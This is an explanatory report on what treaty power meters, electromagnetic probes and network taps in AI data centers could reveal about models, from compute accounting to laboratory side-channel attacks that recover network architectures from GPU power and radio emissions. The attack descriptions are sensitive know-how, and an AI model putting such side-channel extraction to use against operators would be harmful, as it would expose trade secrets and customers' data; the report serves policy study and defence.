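# What treaty power meters and network monitors could reveal about AI models

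## What the meters would measure, and what counts as a leak

An international agreement on artificial intelligence might cap the computation that a company or country may use to train one model, or require notice before a very large training run. To check compliance, inspectors could equip the data centers where training takes place with electricity meters, probes that pick up the electromagnetic fields around a chip, and network taps, which copy or measure the traffic on a data cable without altering it. The readings would help show whether the hardware was doing what its owner had declared.

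Power draw and network traffic are also side channels, which are physical or timing by-products of computation that let an observer infer facts about it. A rival with access to the readings might work out how large a model is, what architecture it has, when its training started, or how efficiently it runs.

The operator is the company or state that runs the monitored data center, and the verifier is the party that checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. Much of the literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The verifier may be an international body, but it may also be the operator's chief competitor.

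### Why look inside a data center

Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) running for months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states can control chips more easily than the data and algorithms that also go into a model, because chips are physical objects.

Some checks don't need the operator's permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating the energy that reaches a facility, using stolen grid data if necessary, and converting it into an approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. They expect such coarse estimates to catch only large violations. A harder problem is that the same accelerators can train a new model one week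 and answer customers' questions with an old one the next. Both jobs consist of basic arithmetic, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so neither a chip count nor an annual electricity bill can be used to tell them apart.

Inspectors could settle the matter by reading the code that the chips run, but that code contains the model's design and learned parameters. Scher and Thiergart suppose that in some futures a government would guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. External sensors appeal to them because a power reading reveals much less than a code review.

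In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects the same problem with AI, where each additional assurance may expose something of strategic value, and each effort to limit that exposure leaves more doubt about compliance.

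### How far the work has come

The idea of checking training through its hardware is only a few years old. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that operators keep a record of each training run, including snapshots of the model during training, so that a verifier could repeat a few segments and see whether the results match. This method tests the runs an operator declares but does not directly reveal undeclared ones, and later proposals add meters largely to fill that gap.

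As of late 2026 no country has signed an agreement of this kind, and no treaty meter is in service. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data center computation could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. They thought separate monitoring devices, however, might take as little as several months to design and install. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI (2026), describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers at which Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early measurements of the power signatures of AI chips. At the time, Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes, and many of the approaches discussed were not ready to deploy at scale.

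*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an undated account of a smaller workshop by the blogger nacicankaya, reports plans for scaled-down demonstrations of network taps made from off-the-shelf parts and describes a field short of people and money. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described a small group of engineers. So nobody can yet point to a secret that leaked through a treaty meter, and the evidence has to come from laboratory attacks on single devices, from prototypes and simulations, and from the longer history of household electricity meters.

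### Where a meter can sit

How much a meter gives away depends first on where it sits.

| Position | What it records | What it mixes in or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one chip | Power draw of a single accelerator, moment by moment | Misses the work of every other chip |
| Server | Combined draw of several accelerators, often eight | Mixes in ordinary processors, memory and fans |
| Rack | Combined draw of several servers | Mixes in network switches and any cooling in the rack |
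| Facility input | Draw of the whole site | Mixes in cooling, lighting, electrical losses and unrelated jobs |
| Cables between servers | Volume and timing of the data that servers exchange, and its content if it is unencrypted | Misses exchanges between chips inside one server |
| External link | Data entering and leaving the site | Misses everything that stays inside |

An electromagnetic probe belongs with the first row. It sits close to a chip and senses the fields that changing currents create, so it can track the chip's activity without anyone cutting into the power cable.

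*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest treatment of these positions. According to the paper, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise readings from individual chips may require redesigned servers with thousands of devices, one between each chip and its power supply. Meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers are a compromise. Meters farther from the chips are cheap but less accurate, because the verifier has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. A verifier who wants accuracy therefore has reason to measure close to the chips, where the readings also reveal the most detail about the operator's work.

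Network taps are also harder to build closer to the chip. The links between neighbouring chips carry terabytes of data per second over proprietary hardware, often in the same package as the chip, so a tap there would be very difficult to build. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards. A tap that stored everything on one of these links would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to keep a random sample or process the data on the spot. Encryption would hide the content unless the operator shared a key, but the volume and timing of the traffic would usually remain visible.

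### Training steps, sampling and averaging

What a meter can pick up depends on what the chips are doing. A neural network is a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeating a cycle called the training step many times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and a formula called the loss function measures their error. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model to compute a correction for each parameter. If many chips have split the batch, each has corrections from only its own share, so they exchange and combine them over the network that connects them. An update rule then changes the parameters, and the next batch begins.

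Power tends to rise while the chips calculate and dip while they wait for one another's data. This produces a regular pulse, whose rate in steps per second is called the step cadence. Engineers can flatten the pulse by overlapping calculation with communication, but this takes work and seldom removes the pulse entirely.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, draws power in a different pattern from training. According to Scher and Thiergart, chips draw more power while they read a prompt, when calculation speed limits them, than while they generate the answer piece by piece, when memory speed limits them. Inference also produces no corrections to the model, so separate copies can serve separate customers with almost no traffic between them, while accelerators in a training run must keep exchanging data.

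Whether a meter can detect any of this depends on its sampling rate, the number of readings it takes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). For example, a hypothetical rack might repeat a five-second cycle, drawing 120 kilowatts during four seconds of calculation and 70 kilowatts during one second of exchange. A meter taking ten readings per second would trace every dip. According to the Nyquist limit, a basic result of signal theory, regular readings can faithfully capture only rhythms slower than half the sampling rate. The rack's cycle repeats 0.2 times per second, so a meter must take more than 0.4 readings per second to register it, which means less than 2.5 seconds between readings. Capturing the shape of the dip requires a considerably higher sampling rate.

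Slower sampling distorts the rhythm but does not erase it. A meter that takes an instantaneous reading every six seconds catches the five-second cycle one second further along each time, so it records a false cycle of thirty seconds. This effect is called aliasing. An observer who knew the sampling interval and had a rough idea of the true cycle's length could calculate the true cycle from the false one.

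Averaging hides the pulse better. A meter with a sixty-second averaging window covers exactly twelve of the rack's steps and reports 110 kilowatts every time. With a sixty-two-second window, which includes part of a thirteenth step, the readings vary by less than one kilowatt, while the rack's actual power swings by fifty. But averaging still reveals the total energy the rack used, which is 110 kilowatts multiplied by the elapsed time. It also preserves changes that take longer than the window, so the readings still show the hour at which a run starts or stops. A second way to coarsen the readings is aggregation, which means metering many devices together and reporting only the sum.

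### What the proposals do with the readings

Baker and colleagues give the verifier two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared work happened, which they propose doing by repeating parts of it on trusted machines. The second is to rule out large undeclared jobs. Sensors serve the second task through compute accounting, in which the verifier measures the hardware's total use, subtracts the declared work and examines the remainder.

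The least intrusive version needs only the number of hours each chip was active, which a meter on the server's power feed can supply. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak and the verifier assumes that efficient training reaches half of that, the declared run accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.6 million would be enough for a hidden job of roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. But if the operator's software reaches only 40 percent of the peak, the same run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, or almost the entire total. An honest operator in that position would have to convince the verifier that its software is less efficient than assumed, which it may well prefer not to disclose.

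A more demanding version multiplies measured power by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy, and adds up the result over time. That number varies with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the temperature and the amount of data moving in and out of memory, so the verifier needs to know something about the workload to interpret the meter. Chips also repeat some calculations during the backward pass to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 times as many.

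The most detailed version compares the pattern of power or traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues see this as a useful safeguard, because if an operator found a way to get more out of its chips than the verifier had assumed, the change might show up as an unfamiliar pattern. For an honest operator, the same sensitivity is a risk, because it could alert a competitor to a new technique soon after its first use.

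Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical of sensors by themselves. They suspect that an operator could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20 percent slower, a loss a state could tolerate. They would therefore let an inspector see the code briefly while recording the power draw of an approved job. Afterwards the inspector would monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again only if the readings drifted from that baseline. They put more trust in a limit on bandwidth. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text in and out, but not the updates that groups would need to exchange in a large training run.

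On confidentiality, Baker and colleagues worry mainly that someone could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into a sensor. They propose simple designs open to both sides, physical scans, disconnection from the internet, and having inspectors read instruments on site under the facility owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Scher and Thiergart focus on access to code, and they doubt that power and bandwidth readings would help a verifier determine a model's architecture or training data. The account of the AViD workshop goes further and counts the noise and coarseness of analog sensors as an advantage where parties fear for their commercial secrets.

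That reassurance is only partial, because a spy can use weaker evidence than a verifier can. A verifier needs evidence that holds up against an operator who is trying to cheat. A good guess about an operator who is behaving normally may be enough for a spy, who may also have other intelligence to combine it with. Readings too weak to prove a violation could therefore still be informative enough to copy from.

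### What counts as leakage

Leakage is anything an observer learns from a measurement beyond what the measurement was meant to establish and what was already known. Let S be an undisclosed fact, such as a model's size, let D be the fact the meter is there to establish, and let K be everything the observer already knows or could look up. The readings M leak information about S if someone who knows K, D and M would assign different probabilities to S than someone who knows only K and D. The amount leaked, averaged over the possible readings, is the conditional mutual information I(S; M | D, K), measured in bits. For example, readings that narrow eight equally likely model sizes to two leak two bits.

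If an operator has declared a ninety-day run on 5,000 accelerators, a meter reading that confirms both figures leaks nothing. The confirmation may be valuable to the verifier, but providing it is the meter's purpose.

Suppose the facility meter shows the site drawing 300 megawatts. The operator never declared this figure, but the local utility has published it in a planning document. The reading is not a leak, because the observer could have looked it up. This exemption covers only the detail in the public record, so if the utility's document gives a yearly average and the meter gives hourly values, any extra information in the hourly values is a leak.

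In a third case, a meter on one rack shows a training step every five seconds until one Tuesday, and every four seconds from then on. The operator has declared nothing about step times, and no public source mentions them. The observer has learned that something in the training process changed, on what day, and by how much the step time fell. This is leakage in the full sense, whether or not it harms the operator. The harm depends on what a competitor could do with the knowledge.

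Baker and colleagues use "leaks" differently, to mean unauthorized access, and they treat narrow access for the sole purpose of verification as authorized. Their definition suits a stolen file better than a meter, because an inspector who is authorized to read the meter can still infer something from it that nobody agreed to disclose. Opening the device and finding no hidden transmitter does not rule this out, because the information is in the legitimate readings.

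Leakage also differs from a covert channel, which is a hidden path for messages that someone creates on purpose. For example, an operator whose agreement forbade a fast link between two groups of chips might make one group vary its power draw in a code that equipment near the other group could detect. The operator would then gain by deceiving the verifier. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the sensors used to detect such signals as conceptually distinct from those used to monitor the chips' work, and they suggest inspections, cameras and physical barriers as further defenses. Coarser readings from the treaty's own meters would reduce leakage but would not close a covert channel that bypasses those meters.

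## Which facts about AI development are worth protecting

The number of bits a meter leaks is a poor guide to the damage. A single bit, such as whether a competitor has begun to train its next model, might change a company's plans for the year, while detailed readings might reveal only facts that don't matter to rivals, such as exactly when a site's cooling pumps switch on.

### Four tests for a secret

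A secret about AI development is strategically valuable if learning it would change a rival's decisions, the rival could not easily find it elsewhere, and it would stay useful long enough to act on. Revealing a recipe usually does more harm than revealing a number, because the rival can use a recipe directly.

The tests about other routes and time draw on *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation RAND. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight's observability is how far outsiders can infer it from a system's behaviour. Some training tricks leave no visible trace, but anyone could notice that a reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers. An insight's shelf life ends when a better technique replaces it or someone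 else discovers it independently. The report does not rank insights by these properties, and leaves each company to decide which of its own deserve protection.

Trade secret law also treats recipes and general facts differently. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The developer xAI objected that this would expose its trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the case, points out that companies can protect a specific recipe more easily than general or abstract information, because a competitor could use the recipe to copy the product.

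But a number can still be useful to a rival. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists several ways a lagging company can catch up, including simply learning that something is possible. Even from a sudden drop in a competitor's step time, a rival would learn that there was something to look for.

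### Applying the tests

Weights, the parameter values of a finished model, are the clearest case. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security to match five grades of attacker. Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately and adapt it without doing any research. A rival can get part of the same benefit through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers, but the result is usually weaker than the original.

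Training methods offer a longer-lasting advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that tunes a model toward the answers people prefer. A rival that had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, though it would still have had to train those models with its own chips, data and engineers.

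Much of the raw text in training data is available to everyone, but choosing the sources and working out how to clean them takes long experimentation. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many companies regard this selection and processing as the "secret recipe" of their models.

Architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside a model, is harder to keep secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters, and see its design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders might partly infer a closed model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times. The secrets left to protect are mostly the developer's departures from common practice. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses for training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. A rival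 could use these settings directly, but they suit a particular model and dataset, and a well-equipped rival can find its own good values with small trial runs.

A rival can learn roughly what a developer spends from a model's parameter count and total training compute, but not how to spend as well. Regulators already base rules on training compute, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites ease of outside verification as one advantage of the measure. The compute figure becomes more sensitive when a rival also has the model's test scores, because it can then calculate how efficiently the developer trains.

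A rival that learns a developer's training dates and planned releases might bring forward its own launch, or raise money before a stronger product appears. The dates lose this commercial value on the day of the announcement. Until then, a hostile state might also use them to time sabotage for when an interruption would do the most damage. Brookings, a US think tank, warns in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* that data centers may attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

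The tests work poorly for customers' data, such as the questions and documents people send to a model, because a leak would mainly harm the customer rather than the operator. A medical question can stay sensitive for a lifetime even if no AI company would ever act on it.

For taps, the last column of the table assumes unencrypted traffic.

| Fact | Verdict | Main reason | Could a power or traffic meter reach it? |
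|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protect | A thief can use them at once | Not from rack or site power; a tap could copy them if they cross its cable |
| Training methods | Protect | One recipe can improve many models | Only their effects, such as a shorter training step |
| Training data | Protect the selection and processing | Takes long experiment, and outsiders can infer little of it | Not from power; a tap could copy data in transit |
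| Architecture | Protect the unusual parts | Standard designs are public | Partly, from readings close to the chip or from traffic patterns |
| Hyperparameters | Protect briefly | Usable, but specific to one model | Perhaps the batch size; hardly the learning rate, which leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged |
| Parameter count | Low priority | A number without a recipe | Indirectly, from the volume of traffic |
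| Total training compute | Low priority by itself | Outsiders can often estimate it | Yes, approximately, even from site power |
| Training dates | Protect until release | A rival could change its plans | Yes, if the run is a large part of the site's load |
| Planned releases | Protect until announcement | Same as for training dates | Only as a guess from the end of a run |
| Customers' data | Always protect | The harm falls on third parties and may not fade | Not from site power; a tap could copy it |

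An ordinary power meter reports too little data to reveal a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. A meter that reports one 16-bit reading per second would need about 16,000 years to send that many bits, even if every bit concerned the weights. At a million readings per second, the minimum falls to about six days, so this argument is much weaker for a fast probe beside a chip. A tap on an unencrypted link between servers could copy the weights in about ten seconds if they crossed that link.

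The same argument does not protect a training method, because a method may fit on one page, and even the slow meter could send 6,000 characters in 50 minutes. But a method is hard to identify from power draw, which depends on how hard the chips work and for how long. Many different improvements could shorten a training step by the same amount, so an observer would see that the step was shorter but could not tell which improvement caused it.

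Network taps that record content need much stricter handling than power meters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classifies the captured evidence as confidential because it contains business secrets and customers' data. In the paper's design, the operator keeps the readable copy.

### Are algorithmic secrets worth guarding?

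A hint about a training method could do more harm if such methods are more valuable, and people who study the question disagree about how valuable they are.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateur hackers. He accepted that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would matter little, and that companies might have a few years to learn how to protect the weights of much more powerful systems. But they were already developing the methods for those systems, and a thief could steal those methods immediately.

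Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a trick that halves the compute is worth eight months of the field's average progress, and one that saves 10 percent is worth about five weeks.

They also found that such ideas leak easily. Their study drew on twenty experts in AI and security and lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight. The experts rated human routes, such as recruited insiders and careless conversation, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An overheard phone call could reveal an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Later security work also covers more than model weights. A contributor to Security Level 5 (an effort to defend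 AI companies against states) who posts as luiscosio describes a scheme that grades training data, test sets and agent tools, as well as weights, by sensitivity.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, to keep its insights from the most capable states, a company might need isolated facilities shielded against electronic emissions, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. Such a company would have to let treaty inspectors install instruments that record the emissions the shielding was meant to contain.

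One counterargument is that ideas spread even without theft. Staff move between companies, and the law firm Fenwick, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advises closer monitoring of high-value employees who are interviewing elsewhere. Denain and Wu write that ideas also spread through publications, rumours, and the study of a leading model's behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation.

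If followers can learn this much without doing the research themselves, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research computing for the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu tested this using the research spending that MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is very uncertain, although that figure is probably too low. The evidence that followers catch up without doing the research themselves is therefore thin.

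OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. This suggests that, at the extreme, a follower who already knew the result of every experiment could have reproduced the models for a tenth of the cost.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives some support to each side. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it to show how better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, since its models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek described its methods in public technical reports, so competitors could read about them without stealing anything. Its success also cost more than it first appeared, because the $5.6 million it reported covered only the final run. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

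Both sides can agree that a good method saves a great deal of money. They disagree about how long it would stay secret if nobody stole it. A hint from a meter matters little if the method will be published three months later, but much more if the developer could have kept it secret for two years. Who reads the meter also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the compute, data and talent to apply it. Most thieves lack these, but a rival power that had signed a treaty on frontier AI would probably have all three.

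### What companies already publish

What a meter would add depends on how much is already public about companies' computing, and that public record has grown quickly. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, became public in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the filing gives a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter. The filing also names the main suppliers and the four families of chips that Anthropic uses. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

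Another company's filings can reveal information about a company that publishes nothing itself. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) found that a SpaceX filing had disclosed a reported contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. OpenAI had filed only confidentially as of August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it has published its data centers' power capacity, which is closer to what a power meter would measure. That capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

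Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses such figures to estimate how much computing five leading developers used, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the estimate is 1.7 million, with a 90 percent interval from about 1.3 to 2.2 million. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's machines with many other users, the interval is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Because observers already know more about OpenAI's computing, the same site meter would reveal less new information about OpenAI than about Google DeepMind.

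Spending is only a rough measure of computing, however. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, of which $5.0 billion went on short-term contracts that cost significantly more for comparable computing. Denain and Wu assumed prices between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour for the two Chinese developers, so a billion dollars could buy anywhere from 333 million to 667 million chip-hours. Estimates of Anthropic's future commitments also differ. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives roughly $800 billion. A meter that recorded actual use would remove much of this uncertainty, and so would leak information that spending figures don't reveal.

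Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use such knowledge. Forlini quotes its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its needs and adjust their strategies. These companies own the buildings where much of Anthropic's work runs, so they can already measure the power it draws. For a developer that rents its chips, a treaty meter might reveal little that its commercial rivals do not already know, but a foreign government would be seeing the data for the first time.

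### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 members of the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed that companies publish much more information. They want to make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any such slowdown requires companies to account for their computing, because otherwise a company could continue forbidden work on unmonitored chips. United Nations (2025) advice on verifying frontier AI already included the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could check immediately or soon.

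*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip type, the time, the user and, for research, the code and datasets. It then sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, estimates how much hardware stood idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the result. In the paper's example, 64 percent of compute goes to research on capabilities, 19 percent to serving customers and 7 percent is idle, with most of the rest divided between safeguards and other research. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

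The proposal separates facts that a company can publish from facts that only an auditor should see. The company would publish the shares and the ratios it uses to convert different chips into a common unit. The code, datasets and users would stay in the log. The company would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects, but only from the research that does not advance capabilities. This is consistent with the group's earlier argument, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal.

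By this standard, much of what a site meter shows about the broad use of a data center can be published. But the published shares of computing in each category can reveal more when combined with other public facts. If outsiders know that a company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips, and it reports that 64 percent of its computing over two weeks went to capabilities research, they can work out that this research used about 215 million chip-hours. They still could not tell when a large training run began, because experiments, data generation and training all fall into the same category. Hourly power readings from the training site could reveal the date.

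## How one chip's power and emissions reveal the network it runs

A site meter might report once an hour, but a sensor beside a single chip can record changes that last a thousandth of a second or less. Researchers have used such recordings to work out the layout of neural networks and, in a few small cases, their weights. All of this evidence comes from laboratories where the researchers acted as the attackers, and none of the experiments below measured the training of a leading model.

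### From arithmetic to a trace

A chip draws current when its transistors switch, and different operations switch different numbers of them. Multiplying two large tables of numbers keeps the arithmetic units busy. Replacing every negative number in a table with zero takes hardly any arithmetic, but the chip still has to move the whole table in and out of memory. The supply current therefore varies with the kind of work, and so does the magnetic field it creates around the power cable. Clocks and voltage regulators on the board also radiate weak radio signals. Researchers call a recording of any of these signals a trace.

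A neural network passes data through a sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* why the layers show up separately in a GPU's power trace. The GPU spreads each operation over many small processors and waits for all of them to finish before it starts the next. Its power drops sharply during each wait, which divides the trace into one segment per operation. A segment's height and shape depend mainly on the kind of operation, and its length depends on the amount of work.

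They also found that the signal varied with the kind of operation and the size of the data, but not with the particular numbers in the calculation. This is why a trace can reveal a network's layout without revealing any of its weights.

Suppose a trace shows four milliseconds at 280 watts, half a millisecond at 190 watts, and then eight milliseconds at 280 watts. An observer who had seen similar traces might conclude that the chip performed two multiplications with a simpler operation between them, and that the second multiplication involved twice as much arithmetic. But the arithmetic could have doubled for several reasons, such as the layer having twice as many outputs or twice as many inputs.

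Each layer's output must fit the next layer's input, which rules out many possible networks. In image networks, a convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time, the output width is the input width plus twice the padding added at each edge, minus the kernel width, plus one. With one pixel of padding, a picture 32 pixels wide gives an output 32 pixels wide if the kernel is three pixels across, and 30 pixels wide if it is five. An observer who is unsure of the kernel width can therefore check which output width fits the next segment. Maia and colleagues estimated each layer's settings separately, then used a computer to find the whole numbers closest to those estimates that satisfied all such constraints at once.

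Radio signals carry the same information farther than the magnetic field around a power cable, which fades within millimetres. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, describes the GPU as an unintended AM radio transmitter. Its components radiate a steady carrier wave, and each burst of memory access changes the strength of that wave. The received signal is roughly the carrier multiplied by the pattern of memory activity. Because each kind of layer uses memory differently, an observer can tell the layers apart from across a room.

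Matching segments to layers requires examples. Researchers typically run their own networks on a similar chip, record the traces, label every segment, and train a recognition program on these examples. The program's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the examples resemble the target.

### Picking a known model from a list

"Extracting" a model from its power draw can mean recognising which of several known models is running, reconstructing the layout of an unknown model, or recovering the weights. These differ greatly in difficulty and in the harm they could do.

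The easiest task is recognizing which known network a chip is running. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, placed an electromagnetic probe above the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running AI in devices. The chip ran one of fifteen well-known image networks, and a recognition program identified the network from a single trace 99 percent of the time. This worked even though the test networks had random weights new to the program, because changing the weights barely altered the trace.

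The method would have failed on any network outside its list of fifteen until someone added that network. A correct choice among fifteen equally likely candidates gives the observer at most 3.9 bits of information. All the detail about the network's layers and sizes comes from its published description.

A very slow meter can be enough for this task. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) targeted transformers using only the sensors built into the GPU, which Nvidia's own monitoring software reads. An older kind of transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output word by word. On a laptop GPU, power rose by a small step while the encoder worked, then climbed in further steps as the decoder's text grew longer. For an image network on the same GPU, the readings stayed flat at about 27.5 watts because the individual layers ran too fast to show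 up at seven readings per second.

For the main test, the researchers switched to an A40, a GPU made for data centers, and recorded two minutes of continuous work at a time. The chip drew different amounts of power and warmed at different rates depending on which of eight public language models, from four families, it was running. The program identified the right family 89 percent of the time on average. Within a family, it then always identified the right number of layers or attention heads (parallel units that relate the words of a text to one another).

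Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Four of the eight models belonged to one family, T5, so always guessing "T5" would have been right half the time. In the Meta family, the perfect score for counting layers came from choosing between only two models, which provides one bit of information. The paper describes these results as extracting a model's architecture, but the program could only choose among configurations it had already seen.

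Still, the result held up when other jobs shared the GPU. The average for the model family was 89.25 percent while a second program multiplied matrices. *Energon* reports that Nvidia responded by advising customers to switch off such telemetry for sensitive work. Switching off one source may not be enough. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of attacks that use heat, notes that when a computer blocks access to its energy readings, its clock frequency and GPU power often stay readable. The survey considers a few tens of readings per second enough to identify a workload.

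### Reconstructing an unknown architecture

To reconstruct a network that is not on any list of known networks, an observer has to identify its layers one by one. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a network of 100 layers, with only five possible types for each layer, could take about 10^70 forms, even without counting differences in layer size. Specifying one of those forms takes about 232 bits.

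Maia and colleagues reconstructed networks using a magnetic sensor that cost three dollars. They held it a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings per second. After training on 500 networks, their program reconstructed 40 of 64 test networks with every operation in the right place. It labelled 96.8 percent of the readings correctly, but that figure is high because three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which last long and are easy to recognise. When it reported average pooling, a brief operation that shrinks an image, it was right only 37 percent of the time. Even so, reconstructed copies of seven standard networks scored about as well as the originals when trained on the same images.

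*DeepTheft* (2023) showed that software could replace the sensor. Intel and AMD processors report their own energy use so that programs can manage it, and cloud services use this feature widely. *DeepTheft* collected about 1,000 of these readings per second while an ordinary processor ran a network, and recovered the architecture of large, deep models. It used one neural network to recognise shapes in the energy trace and another to track their order, according to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey of the field.

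Xiao and colleagues removed the need to touch the computer or run anything on it. Their equipment, an antenna and a radio receiver, fits in a backpack. In the standard test, it stood one metre from the computer and took eight million readings per second, which the researchers reduced to 10,000 per second. An average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. A typical test network had about 150 layers, so each layer took up less than a millisecond of the recording, or around eight of the reduced readings.

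The researchers tested the method on five models of consumer GPU and 260 networks that were new to it. It labelled 97.6 percent of the readings with the right type of layer and correctly estimated 94.0 percent of the layers' settings, such as kernel size or the number of attention heads. A stricter measure counts how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the reconstructed sequence. That number averaged 14 percent of the network's length, or about one error for every seven layers, and was 20 percent for ResNet-101, a deep image network.

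Walls made little difference, with 85.7 percent of the settings correct behind concrete and 88.4 percent in the open. Distance mattered more. The share of correctly labelled readings fell from 86.7 percent at five metres to 42.3 percent at seven.

The "unseen" test networks in this work were new arrangements of familiar parts, and the method can identify a layer only if its type and settings appeared in the training examples. Kernels of even width, which are unusual, were enough to cause trouble. The recognition program would therefore have little to go by on the unusual layers that a developer would most want to protect. Each such layer would still show up as a segment, so a rival could see that the chip was doing something unfamiliar at a certain point in every pass, and for how long.

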